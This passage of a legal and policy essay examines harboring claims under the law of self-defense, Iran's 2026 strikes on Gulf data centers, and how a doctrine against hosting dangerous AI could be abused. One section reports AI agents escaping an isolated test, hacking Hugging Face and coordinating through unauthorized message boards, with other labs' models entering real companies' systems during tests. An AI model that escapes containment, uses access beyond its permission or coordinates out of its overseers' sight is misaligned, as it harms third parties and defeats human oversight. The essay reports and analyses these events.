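The two counts measure slightly different things, because a state can assert a broad right of self-defense without adopting the unwilling-or-unable test. Still, the Netherlands explicitly endorsed the test in 2021, so Brunnée and Toope's figure of five is now too low. Belgium had also moved to a broader position. Azerbaijan was chairing the Non-Aligned Movement at the time, which shows how little the movement's declaration commits its members. China opposed such force in what Just Security calls perhaps its strongest statement to date.

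Russia, India and Pakistan were among the states that gave unclear answers. Russia said that if a government is using all available means against terrorists and is open to cooperation, other states must ask for its consent. Putin made no such exception when he threatened Georgia in 2002. India listed three conditions: repeated attacks, an unwilling host, and a host that actively supports and sponsors the attack. Just Security thinks all three must probably be met, in which case India's rule protects a host state that is merely weak. Pakistan said it had refrained from using force against armed groups in a country that did not consent, presumably Afghanistan, but within five years it was bombing them there.

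None of these counts measures support for the harboring doctrine, because governments have said much less about whether a state may also strike the host state's army.

### The case for the test

The simplest defense of the test is that it follows from necessity, a limit on self-defense that everyone accepts. Under that limit, other states don't need to use force if the host state can and will stop the group itself. Noam Lubell, a legal scholar whom Brunnée and Toope quote, concludes that the test only adds a condition states must meet and gives them no new permission.

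Deeks accepts the test but wants to make it stricter. She would have an attacked state consider six things:

- whether it can get the host state's consent or cooperation;
- how serious the threat from the group is;
- whether it has asked the host state to act and allowed time for an answer;
- what control and capacity the host state has, on a reasonable assessment;
- what means are proposed for suppressing the threat;
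- how the two states have dealt with each other before.

She argues that clear conditions would reduce the use of force. A host state would know what it had to do to avoid being attacked, and an attacked state would have to gather better information before deciding. Powerful states would benefit too, because any state can invoke a vague test. Her example is Turkey, which might favor a loose test but would object if Iran used it to pursue Kurdish rebels on Turkish soil.

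Under Deeks's conditions, Israel's apparent failure to ask Qatar to expel Hamas's leaders would weaken Israel's case, while Pakistan's repeated requests to the Taliban would strengthen Pakistan's. But an accusing state would still judge its own compliance, and Deeks concedes that one might wonder whether "bad states" could follow the letter of a detailed rule but ignore its spirit.

Ohlin (2022), in *Disentangling the Unwilling or Unable Standard for Foreign Intervention*, questions whether the standard is a single test, arguing that "unwilling" and "unable" have different justifications. The distinction seems right, since an unwilling government has done something wrong and an unable one may not have.

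### Congo v. Uganda and the restrictive view

The International Court of Justice directly addressed a harboring claim in a 2005 decision. Ugandan forces advanced deep into the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1998, and Uganda argued that it was defending itself against rebels based in the east of the country. The Court rejected the plea of self-defense because it found no satisfactory proof that the Congolese government had been involved in the rebels' attacks. It added that seizing airports and towns hundreds of kilometers from the border did not seem proportionate to the attacks.

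The judges also considered an earlier period, when the country was called Zaire, and declined to treat its government's inaction against the rebels as tolerance. The border region was mountainous and remote, the central government was almost absent from it, and Uganda could not stop the rebels there either. On this reasoning, a government does not harbor a group merely by failing to reach it.

The Court did not decide whether a state may ever defend itself against large-scale attacks by a group acting alone. Judges Pieter Kooijmans and Bruno Simma wrote separately that it should have, and that the answer was yes.

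Those who take the restrictive view say no, unless the host state consents or is itself responsible for the attack. Just Security's essay argues that this was the law in 1945 and that states have never agreed on a different reading. Marxsen and Peters (2019) summarize Dire Tladi, a South African lawyer, as concluding that self-defense against an "innocent" state is unlawful. The view has appeal for people who live near a militant camp but whose government attacked nobody. But it may leave an attacked state with no effective remedy if the host state cannot stop the group and does not agree to let anyone else do it. Brunnée and Toope, who reject the unwilling-or-unable test, admit that a rule this strict can require the impossible.

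### Self-defense without blaming the host

Tsagourias (2025), in *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors*, defends a right to strike such groups but rejects the unwilling-or-unable test as a basis for it. He objects that the test is undefined and does not justify using force on the territory of a state that attacked nobody.

His own argument has two stages. First, an armed attack is a fact that triggers the right of self-defense whoever commits it, so the attacked state may use force against the group that attacked it. Second, this use of force infringes the host state's sovereignty, but the law of state responsibility excuses violations incidental to lawful self-defense.

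This would make much of the harboring claim unnecessary, because an accusing state could strike the group without first showing that the host was at fault. It would not support attacks on the host's army unless the host had taken part in the group's attack.

The second stage is more doubtful because the law does not excuse breaches of peremptory norms. Tsagourias replies that host states usually complain about their sovereignty rather than about an illegal use of force, and that only the ban on aggression is firmly established as peremptory. Azaria, like many lawyers, considers the whole ban on force peremptory. If she is right, and if bombing a group's camp counts as force against the host state, his excuse is not available. Tsagourias also does not cover necessity and proportionality in his article, and the host state's conduct would probably matter again in assessing them.

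### Latin American objections and the burden on weak states

By 2017, Latin American states had engaged in the debate outside the Non-Aligned Movement, contrary to Brunnée and Toope's claim that none had. The Rio Group had rejected Colombia's raid in 2008, and Cuba and Venezuela had objected to the strikes in Syria. Mexico and Brazil have since explicitly rejected the use of force without the host's consent. Montiel Mogollón (2021), a lawyer in Mexico City, reads the 2021 meeting as proof that too few states have spoken in favor of a right to use such force to make it customary law.

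The objection is partly that weak states bear the risk. Brunnée and Toope note that states have applied the test only in the global South, and they ask whether France could have used it in Belgium after the Islamic State attacks on Paris, though nobody suggested that it could. A weak but willing government must either consent to foreign strikes or suffer them anyway. Defenders of the test can answer that armed groups tend to base themselves in weak states. That explains the pattern, but a government that is doing its best still has no way to avoid being bombed.

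Brunnée and Toope would limit the test to cases where a group has displaced the host state's control of territory, or where the host is harboring the group and refuses to act. Such a rule might win wider support. States are still divided over whether a group's attack justifies force in a country that has not consented, so a rule allowing it has not become customary law.

### What accusing states paid

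An accusing state may care less about the law than about the consequences it will face for a strike. The Security Council did not sanction any of the accusing states in the table over these episodes.

| Case | Main response | Cost to the accusing state | US position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and Georgia, 2002 | OSCE appeal for calm | Georgia asked to join NATO | Criticized the bombing and opposed further strikes |
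| Israel and Syria, 2003 | Criticism from most of the Security Council | Little visible | Blamed Syria |
| Israel and Lebanon, 2006 | Objections to the scale of the response; a critical UN inquiry | A 34-day war | Did not criticize Israel |
| Colombia and Ecuador, 2008 | OAS finding of a violation | An apology, a promise not to repeat the raid, and more than two years of damaged relations | Supported Colombia |
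| Iran and Pakistan, 2024 | Retaliation by Pakistan | A brief diplomatic break | Condemned Iran's strike |
| Israel and Qatar, 2025 | Condemnation by all 15 Council members | An apology, and an American guarantee for Qatar | Joined the condemnation |
| Pakistan and Afghanistan, since 2025 | Retaliation and mediation | A continuing border conflict | Offered to mediate |

The United States paid something too. Deeks notes that its relations with Pakistan came under serious strain after the raid that killed bin Laden.

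Uganda paid the most. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered it to pay Congo $325 million for killings, looting and other damage during the war, as well as for the invasion itself. The Court could hear the case because both governments had accepted its jurisdiction in advance. Russia never accepted it in this general way, and Israel, Colombia and the United States had withdrawn their acceptance, so a host state would find it much harder to sue them there.

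Legal reasoning explains some of these differences. In 2006, Argentina accepted Israel's right to defend itself but objected to the scale of its response, which is a legal distinction. Deeks presumes that the United States criticized Russia's bombing of Georgia because it disagreed with how Russia had applied the test. But Russia had not claimed to apply any test, and the United States' friendship with Georgia explains the criticism at least as well.

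Law does not seem to be the main factor in how other governments respond. Colombia had a stronger legal case than Israel because its raid was limited and hit a real base, while Israel's 2003 strike hit a camp that may have been empty. Yet Colombia had to accept a formal finding that it had violated Ecuador's sovereignty, and Israel faced only speeches.

The support of a powerful ally better explains Israel's experience, since Washington blamed Syria in 2003 but supported Qatar, its own partner, in 2025. However, American support did not prevent the OAS finding against Colombia. The United States has no veto in the OAS, and most of the region sided with Ecuador. The host state's friends, and the body they can complain to, may therefore matter more than the accusing state's ally.

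Seven cases are too few to establish which factors determine the consequences for an accusing state. Suppose there were only three yes-or-no factors: whether the state had just suffered a grave attack, whether it hit only the harbored group, and whether Washington took its side. These allow eight combinations, more than there are cases, and the real list of factors is longer. The cases are also not a random sample. A strike that nobody protested is unlikely to become well known, so a list of famous strikes probably overstates how severe the consequences usually are.

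## How Iran accused Gulf host states and struck data centers in 2026

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Iran soon told the United Nations that the UAE and its neighbors had let the United States use their territory to attack Iran. This is the closest real case of a state striking computing facilities in countries it accused of harboring an enemy. But Iran accused its neighbors of harboring another state's armed forces, not a private group, as it had accused Pakistan of doing two years earlier, or a dangerous AI project.

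### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

The war began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The same day, Iran launched hundreds of drones and missiles at US military facilities and other targets in neighboring states.

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, rents out computing power and storage from its data centers. It said that drones had "directly struck" two of them in the UAE and that a drone strike nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). In Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt could not tell whether Iran had narrowly missed the Bahrain data center or had been aiming at something else. In *Clouds of war* (2026), UNIDIR, the UN's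 disarmament research institute, counts all three as targets and calls this the first documented time that anyone deliberately targeted commercial data centers in a military operation. Four days after the drone strikes, American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran, according to Moffet and Travers's *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*.

Several large banks in the UAE had outages after the strikes. IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* reported that Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's mobile app and call center stopped working, as did the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem. The bank blamed a "region-wide IT disruption". The timing suggests that damage to Amazon's data centers caused the banks' outages, but The National cautioned that this was unclear. *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026) described the disruption as localized and limited, unlike earlier software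 failures at Amazon that caused outages worldwide.

The disruption lasted much longer than Amazon first expected. In early March the company estimated that restoring power and connectivity would take at least a day. By 30 April it expected to need several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). In September, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that Amazon could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones, which are clusters of data centers kept physically apart as a safeguard. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reported that the Bahrain damage had spread across several zones and was more than Amazon had designed its services to withstand. The near miss in March probably does not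 explain all of the Bahrain damage, because Iran reportedly hit Amazon there again.

### Iran's changing reasons

Iranian state television said that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the branch of Iran's military that launched the drones, had attacked to "identify the role of these centres" in helping enemy forces and their intelligence work, according to the translation Just Security quotes. The Intercept, a US news site, took the statement to mean that Iran wanted to highlight this role. Under the quoted translation, Iran did not know what the data centers did, but under The Intercept's reading, it was publicizing something it already believed. Neither version came with public evidence that any military was using the data centers.

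The Guards and media close to them then threatened many more sites, and the reasons changed:

- On 11 March, the Tasnim news agency listed dozens of facilities in the region as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure", including data centers owned by Microsoft and Google, The Intercept reported.
- On 31 March, the Guards named 18 companies as potential targets. They called American technology and AI companies "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets", according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026). A day later, an Iranian strike damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain, according to a Financial Times source cited by Pattanaik (2026), in *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*.
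- In early April, a senior officer threatened Stargate, OpenAI's $30 billion AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with "complete and utter annihilation", The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported. He said Iran would retaliate if the United States went ahead with its threats against Iranian power plants, according to Tarre (2026), in *Iran threat puts Stargate UAE data centre in focus*.
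- On 21 July, after President Trump had declared a ceasefire over, the Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. CNBC could not verify this, wrote Nicol-Schwarz and Lim (2026), in *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*. The Guards said they were responding to American strikes on the construction site of a nuclear power plant, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026).

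The accusation about assassinations concerned what the companies were doing, but the stated reasons for the Stargate threat and the July attack were unrelated to what those sites did. Of Iran's named targets, Stargate came closest to being an AI project. Iran threatened it to deter Washington and did not claim that the AI systems there were dangerous.

Amazon in Bahrain remained a target while Iran's explanation changed from military support to assassinations and then to retaliation. This suggests that Iran chose its targets before its reasons, although a government at war can have several reasons for the same attack.

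### Iran's letters to the UN

Iran's ambassador to the UN, Amir-Saeid Iravani, made the case against the host states in a long series of letters. *Strikes on US Bases Deemed Legitimate Self-Defense* (2026), from the Iranian news site Eghtesad Online, summarizes his 9 March reply to complaints from Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain. Iravani wrote that states must not let others use their territory to cause harm abroad, and that these three had let American forces use theirs to attack Iran. He argued that this made them aggressors under Article 3(f) of the *Definition of Aggression*, which covers letting another state use one's territory to attack a third. He cited Article 51 of the UN Charter and said that Iran had struck only "the bases and facilities of aggressors in the region", after giving notice through various channels. He said the strikes did not infringe the sovereignty of the countries where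 those bases stood.

The last claim is hard to reconcile with the others. A missile that lands in Bahrain without Bahrain's consent infringes its sovereignty, whoever owns the building it hits. And if Bahrain was an aggressor, Iran had no need to deny attacking it.

Article 3(f) also requires that the guest state's attack was itself aggression. Iran has a much better argument on this point than Russia has against the Baltic states, because the United States and Israel started the fighting in February. In the American Article 51 letter, US ambassador Waltz (2026) wrote that Trump had sought a diplomatic settlement and that Iran had "refused to negotiate in good faith", but failed negotiations are not an armed attack. Even if Iran was the victim of aggression, it had to show that each host state had allowed the United States to use its territory for that aggression.

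Iravani's most specific evidence concerns flights after Iran had begun its strikes. In letters The National reported in March, he alleged that American aircraft had operated from or through the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait between 15 and 20 March. For Kuwait he cited a single drone, which he said had gathered intelligence for fighter jets at 17:41 on 17 March. Others can check these details, but flights in mid-March cannot justify strikes that began on 28 February. By mid-March Iran had been attacking these countries for two weeks, and if those attacks were unlawful, the Gulf states could invite American forces to help defend them.

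Iravani's letter of 30 April referred to Iranian monitoring data but included none. *Iran Demands Compensation from Regional States for Role in US-Israeli Aggression* (Eghtesad Online, 2026) prints the letter in full. It relies partly on a remark by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, who had called Jordan and the five Gulf states Iran was accusing "exceptional teammates". The remark shows close cooperation, but Cooper could have been praising them for shooting down Iranian missiles. Iravani also wrote that the Gulf states' denials, "even if true", only confirmed that the attackers had used bases there. That does not follow, and it means Iran would accept no denial from a host state.

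A week earlier he had protested against American "abuse" of the territory of five Gulf states and called it a violation of their sovereignty, according to IranWire's *Iran Claims Gulf States Opened Territory and Airspace to U.S* (2026). That undercut his own case, because Article 3(f) applies only if the host states gave permission, and they had not given it if the United States was violating their sovereignty.

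In March, Iran also demanded compensation from the UAE, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran seeks compensation from UAE over US strikes on its territory* (2026). In April it made the same demand of Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, the UAE and Jordan, The National reported, and it had added Kuwait by the end of the month. Compensation fits the duty Iravani invoked on 9 March better than missiles do, because a state that breaches that duty owes reparation but does not become a lawful target through the breach alone.

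Iran's strongest case would concern an American base that had taken part in attacks on it. That case does not extend to Amazon, an American company that is not part of the American armed forces. The letter of 30 April does not mention data centers.

### The Gulf states' answer and Resolution 2817

The Gulf states denied that anyone had attacked Iran from their territory, and had said beforehand that they would not allow it. In January, the UAE's foreign ministry said the country would not let anyone use its airspace, territory or waters for hostile military action against Iran, The National reported. Bahrain told the UN on behalf of the Gulf Cooperation Council, the bloc of six Arab Gulf monarchies, that the bloc's members had explicitly given such assurances, according to Gulf Daily News. Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in *Qatar Sends Identical Message to UN, UNSC Concerning Iranian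 Attack* (2026) that the government had kept out of regional conflicts and had tried to help Iran talk to other countries.

These states could hardly have promised more without closing the American bases. But a promise that no attack will start from one's territory does not clearly cover support for an attack that starts elsewhere. Iran Daily's *Tehran seeks UNSC action over Arab support for US-Israeli aggression* describes a later letter in which Iran alleged help with logistics, intelligence and air defense, as well as access to bases and airspace. Iravani offered little evidence on the most important point, which is how much of this help the Gulf states gave before Iran first struck them.

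On 11 March, the Security Council adopted *Resolution 2817 (2026)* by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. Bahrain had introduced the text, and a record 136 states co-sponsored it. The Council condemned Iran's attacks on the six Gulf monarchies and Jordan, determined that they broke international law, and demanded that Iran stop immediately. It also affirmed the right of self-defense against Iran's "deplorable armed attacks", and so in effect rejected Iran's claim that it was defending itself against those countries. The Council deplored attacks on civilian targets, including airports, energy installations and "critical civilian infrastructure", but did not mention data centers.

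The resolution also did not mention the American and Israeli attacks that had started the war. China said it shared the Gulf states' concerns but abstained because the text did not fully reflect the "root cause" of the conflict, according to *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails* (Mishra, 2026). Russia's separate draft, which urged all parties to stop fighting without naming any of them, received four votes. The United States could have vetoed any text that condemned its attack, so the Council's silence about it is not evidence that members thought the attack lawful.

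The New Arab's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* reported that Iravani called the resolution "a manifest injustice". The resolution was harsher than the Council's response to Israel six months earlier, a statement that condemned the strike on Qatar without naming the attacker. Iran kept up its attacks, and one reported target is hard to describe as a base of the aggressors. According to a United Nations meeting record, Bahrain's representative described a 5 April drone strike on an ammonia tank in a densely populated area, which could have been catastrophic if the tank had not been empty.

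In July, Qatar responded to Iran's demand for compensation with its own claim against Iran. *Qatar Addresses Two Identical Letters to the United Nations* (2026), from Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records Qatar's position that renewed Iranian attacks violated Resolution 2817 and that Iran owed Qatar compensation for all its losses.

### When a data center is a lawful target

Whether Iran could lawfully use force in the UAE is a separate question from whether it could lawfully strike a data center there. The law of armed conflict governs the choice of targets and binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. A civilian data center therefore stays protected even if its host state is an aggressor, and a state that had no right to go to war may still have a lawful target in a military data center.

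An attacker may aim only at military objectives. According to Just Security, an object qualifies only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A data center that processes military intelligence or runs an army's AI systems would meet the first condition, but one that only stores personnel records for park rangers would not.

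Amazon sells cloud services to the Pentagon, but whether a particular Amazon building is a lawful target depends on how the military uses it or will use it. The United States generally requires its contractors to keep defense data on American soil or on Defense Department premises, so the Emirati data centers are unlikely to have stored sensitive American files. They could more plausibly have run AI software for forces in the region, because nearby servers respond faster, but no public evidence shows that they did.

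The prevailing view is that an attacker who doubts whether an object is a military target must treat it as civilian. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, commanders are to presume that an object is civilian unless the available information shows otherwise. They don't need absolute certainty, and how much doubt is tolerable depends partly on the target's value and the harm a mistake would do.

Under this rule, the word "identify" in Iran's explanation is damaging because an attacker must establish what a facility does before striking it and cannot lawfully bomb it to find out. A drone strike is also a poor way to learn what is on a server. Klonowska and Schmitt think it more likely that Iran struck because its enemies might have been using the data centers, but that mere possibility would not make the strikes lawful either.

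The law is harder to apply to a dual-use data center, which serves both an army and civilians. On the dominant view, the military use makes the whole building a military objective, but lawyers disagree about whether an attacker must count damage to the civilian servers inside. The United States and Israel hold that the attacker need not, while the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count this damage and also take feasible precautions to spare the servers, such as disabling the military's access with a cyber operation instead of a bomb.

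Suppose an air force keeps copies of the same files in three data centers, one of which also runs a city's hospital systems. Destroying that data center would barely hinder the air force, so on the Red Cross view the damage to the hospitals' servers could easily be excessive. On the American view the attacker could ignore the damage to the servers, but it would still have to consider any patients it expected to die as a result.

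Moffet and Travers are stricter, calling attacks on data centers "generally prohibited" and Iran's strikes likely war crimes, partly because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers in a shared building. Their general rule is too broad, since a data center that serves only an army is an ordinary military target. Their argument that governments should keep military computing physically separate from civilian computing is more persuasive.

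Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international lawyer, told The Intercept that a data center could become a target while it was training an AI model for use in current military operations, but that past training would not be enough. An outsider would struggle to know when such training was under way. Another lawyer, León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, told the same outlet that cloud companies often cannot tell what a given data center is supporting. A host government will usually know even less, which makes it hard to show that it permitted a foreign army to use the data center.

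## How an AI harboring doctrine could be copied

An AI harboring doctrine would allow states to coerce or strike a country for hosting a dangerous AI project. No government appears to have adopted one. When Iran hit data centers in the Gulf in 2026, it accused the host states of helping an enemy army, not of sheltering a dangerous AI system. But researchers have published proposals that a government could turn into a doctrine, and governments already blame one another for what private AI companies do.

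### Three texts a doctrine could grow from

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that powerful states will disable a rival's project to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) if it threatens them. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They say a threatened state might start with spying, then move to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and finally missile strikes on data centers, though they think missiles are probably unnecessary.

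Each rival decides for itself whether to sabotage. A state can expect sabotage if "any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", even if that belief is wrong. Hendrycks and his co-authors are mostly predicting what states will do, but a government could easily cite the prediction as permission.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a harboring doctrine. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, contains a draft treaty that would ban large-scale AI training. A member country with "credible evidence" of a banned project could sabotage it with a cyber operation, seize its chips or bomb its hardware, even in a country that never signed. The member would normally have to try sanctions,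 visa bans or the UN Security Council first, but could skip these steps in an emergency. An Executive Council, made up at first of only the United States and China, would review the action afterwards.

Under this draft, a government needs the Council's consensus to inspect a suspicious data center but can decide on its own to bomb it. Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. That is true, but the draft also has the other members promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues base the right to act on Article 51 and write that self-defense may require acting before any attack. Members could accept that among themselves, but they could not take away a non-member's rights. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

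Terranova (2023), in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, writes about armed groups that use AI weapons, not about AI companies. She fears that poor countries will be unable to stop such groups, and that the unwilling-or-unable test will then let stronger states violate their sovereignty "under the guise of self-defense". She would drop the word "unable", so that an attacked state could use force only if the host refused both to act and to accept help. But the attacked state would still judge whether the accepted help was enough, and could act without the host's consent if it decided that it wasn't.

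### An invented case

Suppose State A discovers a secret project abroad that could produce an AI system nobody can control. It announces that it will hold responsible any government that shelters a dangerous AI project, and the host government shuts the project down. Two years later, State B applies the same rule to State C, its main competitor in AI. State B says that a private company is building a dangerous system in a data center near State C's capital.

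State B has the most freedom in arguing the first part of the claim, that there is an attack or threat. Nobody has been hurt, so State B has to rely on what the system might do once the company finishes it. State A never defined "dangerous", so State B can define it to fit the company. The law is against State B here. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, US law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen considered whether Washington could treat China's AI development as an imminent armed attack and concluded that this was extremely unlikely. State B can answer that waiting for a superintelligent system to attack would mean waiting too long. That is a serious argument if such a system could kill everyone, but a government could make it just as easily without believing it.

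A large data center in State C's territory is harder to hide than a band of fighters, but a satellite photograph doesn't show what the computers inside are doing. AI work also crosses borders. Scher and colleagues describe a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and their draft would make each of the three states responsible for stopping its share of the work. State B could accuse whichever of them it most wanted to weaken.

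To show fault, State B will say that State C must have known about the project. India said in 2019 that Pakistan must have known about the camp near Balakot, but the inference is weaker for a data center, where many customers may rent computers in one building. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* reports that in much of Latin America, Africa and Asia, governments provide land and electricity while foreign firms keep control of the chips and models. An accusing state could blame such a government for a project that the government had no means of examining.

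State B then demands the system's weights, the numbers, produced by training, that make it work, and proof that no other copy exists. State C can't prove this, since anyone with access could have copied the file. It also has an honest reason to turn away State B's inspectors, who would see its companies' trade secrets. State B can present either the lack of proof or the refusal of inspectors as an admission of guilt.

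States may copy the doctrine mainly for the remedy it offers. A state that bombs a competitor's data center sets back that competitor's AI industry, whether or not the accusation of harboring was true. Colombia gained no such commercial advantage from bombing a guerrilla camp.

### Sanctions, export controls and cyber operations

State B could damage State C's industry by restricting exports instead of bombing. The United States restricts exports of the advanced chips that AI needs. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earth minerals, which chipmakers need, and has limited their export. Neither government needed a harboring doctrine to do this. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) explains that sanctions rest on each country's own law, so a government can impose them without showing that anyone broke international law. A state must show a breach before it takes countermeasures,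 which are responses that would otherwise be illegal.

A doctrine would therefore add little to what a state can do alone with sanctions, but it could help the state recruit other states. Kurosaki notes that parallel sanctions by allies do not amount to a joint finding that the target broke the law. A rule against hosting dangerous AI could give allies grounds for such a finding.

The US government has already made an accusation that resembles part of a harboring claim. On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese AI developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, which the agencies called distillation. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that the agencies said this was "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that China's foreign ministry called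 the accusations unfounded.

The alleged wrong was copying American products in breach of their terms of use, not sheltering a dangerous project. But the phrase about awareness amounts to blaming a government for tolerating what private companies do. A claim qualified by "likely" may be good enough for a security advisory, but it would be a poor basis for a cyberattack and a worse one for a missile strike.

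China has also accused a Western government of using AI security as a pretext. In November, after Britain warned that China was highly likely to use AI often for hacking by 2028, a Chinese spokesperson accused Britain of reviving an old complaint about hacking to hold back Chinese AI, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026). Britain's forecast was about hacking by China, not about a group China was sheltering. The forecast could be correct and still help Britain's AI companies.

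Cyber operations are harder to classify because governments disagree about when an intrusion is unlawful. Kurosaki reports that France and the African Union object to any unauthorized access by a foreign state. Most Western governments consider an intrusion unlawful only if it causes damage or a loss of function, or interferes with a government's work. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided taking a clear position. Corn and Jensen think that corrupting the data used to train an AI system would usually not amount to a use of force.

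A state with skilled hackers could therefore sabotage a foreign AI project quietly and deny it, as Russia denied its air raids on Georgia in 2002. It would need a doctrine mainly if someone caught it, or if it wanted others to take the sabotage as a warning.

### Honest mistakes and the cover they give

Even honest governments would often accuse the wrong country. Suppose, for illustration, that intelligence agencies watch 200 large data centers, two of which host banned projects. The agencies detect 90 percent of violating sites and wrongly flag 5 percent of innocent ones.

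| | Sites | Chance of an accusation | Expected accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violators | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |
| Innocent sites | 198 | 5% | 9.9 |
| All sites | 200 | | 11.7 |

Only about 15 percent of the accusations (1.8 of 11.7) would be right. There are 99 innocent sites for every guilty one, so even a small error rate in the agencies' methods produces many false accusations.

These mistakes would help dishonest accusers pass off their lies as errors. If governments also made three accusations they knew to be false, 9.9 of the 12.9 false accusations would still be honest errors. An observer who learned only that State B's accusation was false would have to conclude that State B had probably made a mistake. State B could encourage this conclusion by saying that its evidence came from sources it could not reveal. People still argue about how far the false claims America made in 2003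 about Iraq's weapons were honest errors. Real violators would benefit too, because their denials would sound like those of the innocent hosts.

A second check would make accusations much more reliable. If inspectors visited every flagged site, had the same error rates as the agencies, and made mistakes unrelated to the agencies' mistakes, about 1.6 true and 0.5 false accusations would remain, so roughly three in four would be right.

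### The AI break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents developed by OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reported that the test environment was highly isolated and that the agents hacked the platform while pursuing the task they had been given. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*. In August, Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, reported that the agents had coordinated through unauthorized message boards. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

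Other US companies had similar incidents. Anthropic (2026) disclosed four in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Meta's and Google's models also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported.

An accusing state could have built a harboring claim against the United States. The intrusions were real and came from projects run by American companies. But the state would have had trouble proving fault, because nothing suggests that the US government knew of the attack on Hugging Face in advance. The White House's first public response was to monitor the situation (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*).

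Authorities then pursued the companies. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned formal investigations of both companies. Lawsuits like California's are evidence against a charge that the United States tolerates such attacks, though an accusing state could object that they come after the damage.

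No government appears to have blamed the United States as the host. China came closest in September, when Chen Yixin, its minister of state security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as cybersecurity risks. He wrote that "some countries and organizations" could now carry out complex hacking quickly and in bulk. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that he did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. China could have made a stronger accusation in the words of Xi Jinping, who said in 2015 that no state should "connive at" cyber activities that undermine other countries' security.

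This restraint has ordinary explanations. Hugging Face, the best-known victim, is itself an American company, based in New York. The European Union can regulate American companies that sell in its market, so it does not need to accuse their government. The United States is also too powerful for most countries to threaten. If agents from a laboratory in a small country had broken into an American company, Washington might have spoken more harshly about that country. If Washington had announced an AI harboring doctrine that spring, it would have had to explain why July's attack was different.

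### Whether other states would copy it

An AI doctrine would be easier to misuse than the doctrine of 2001. Bush was responding to an attack that everyone had seen, while an AI accusation could rest on a forecast and secret intelligence. Dangerous AI sites are also harder to tell from ordinary ones. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that states might hit data centers that merely run everyday AI services, and they want more openness to prevent this. Until states agree to that openness, an accuser can claim that an ordinary site is dangerous, and a host can pass off a dangerous site as an ordinary one.

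The doctrine might not change much, because states have already attacked technology sites without it. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's uranium enrichment, and the two countries' air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran hit Amazon's data centers without any rule about dangerous AI. If a government would probably strike anyway, a new doctrine can't make a strike much more likely.

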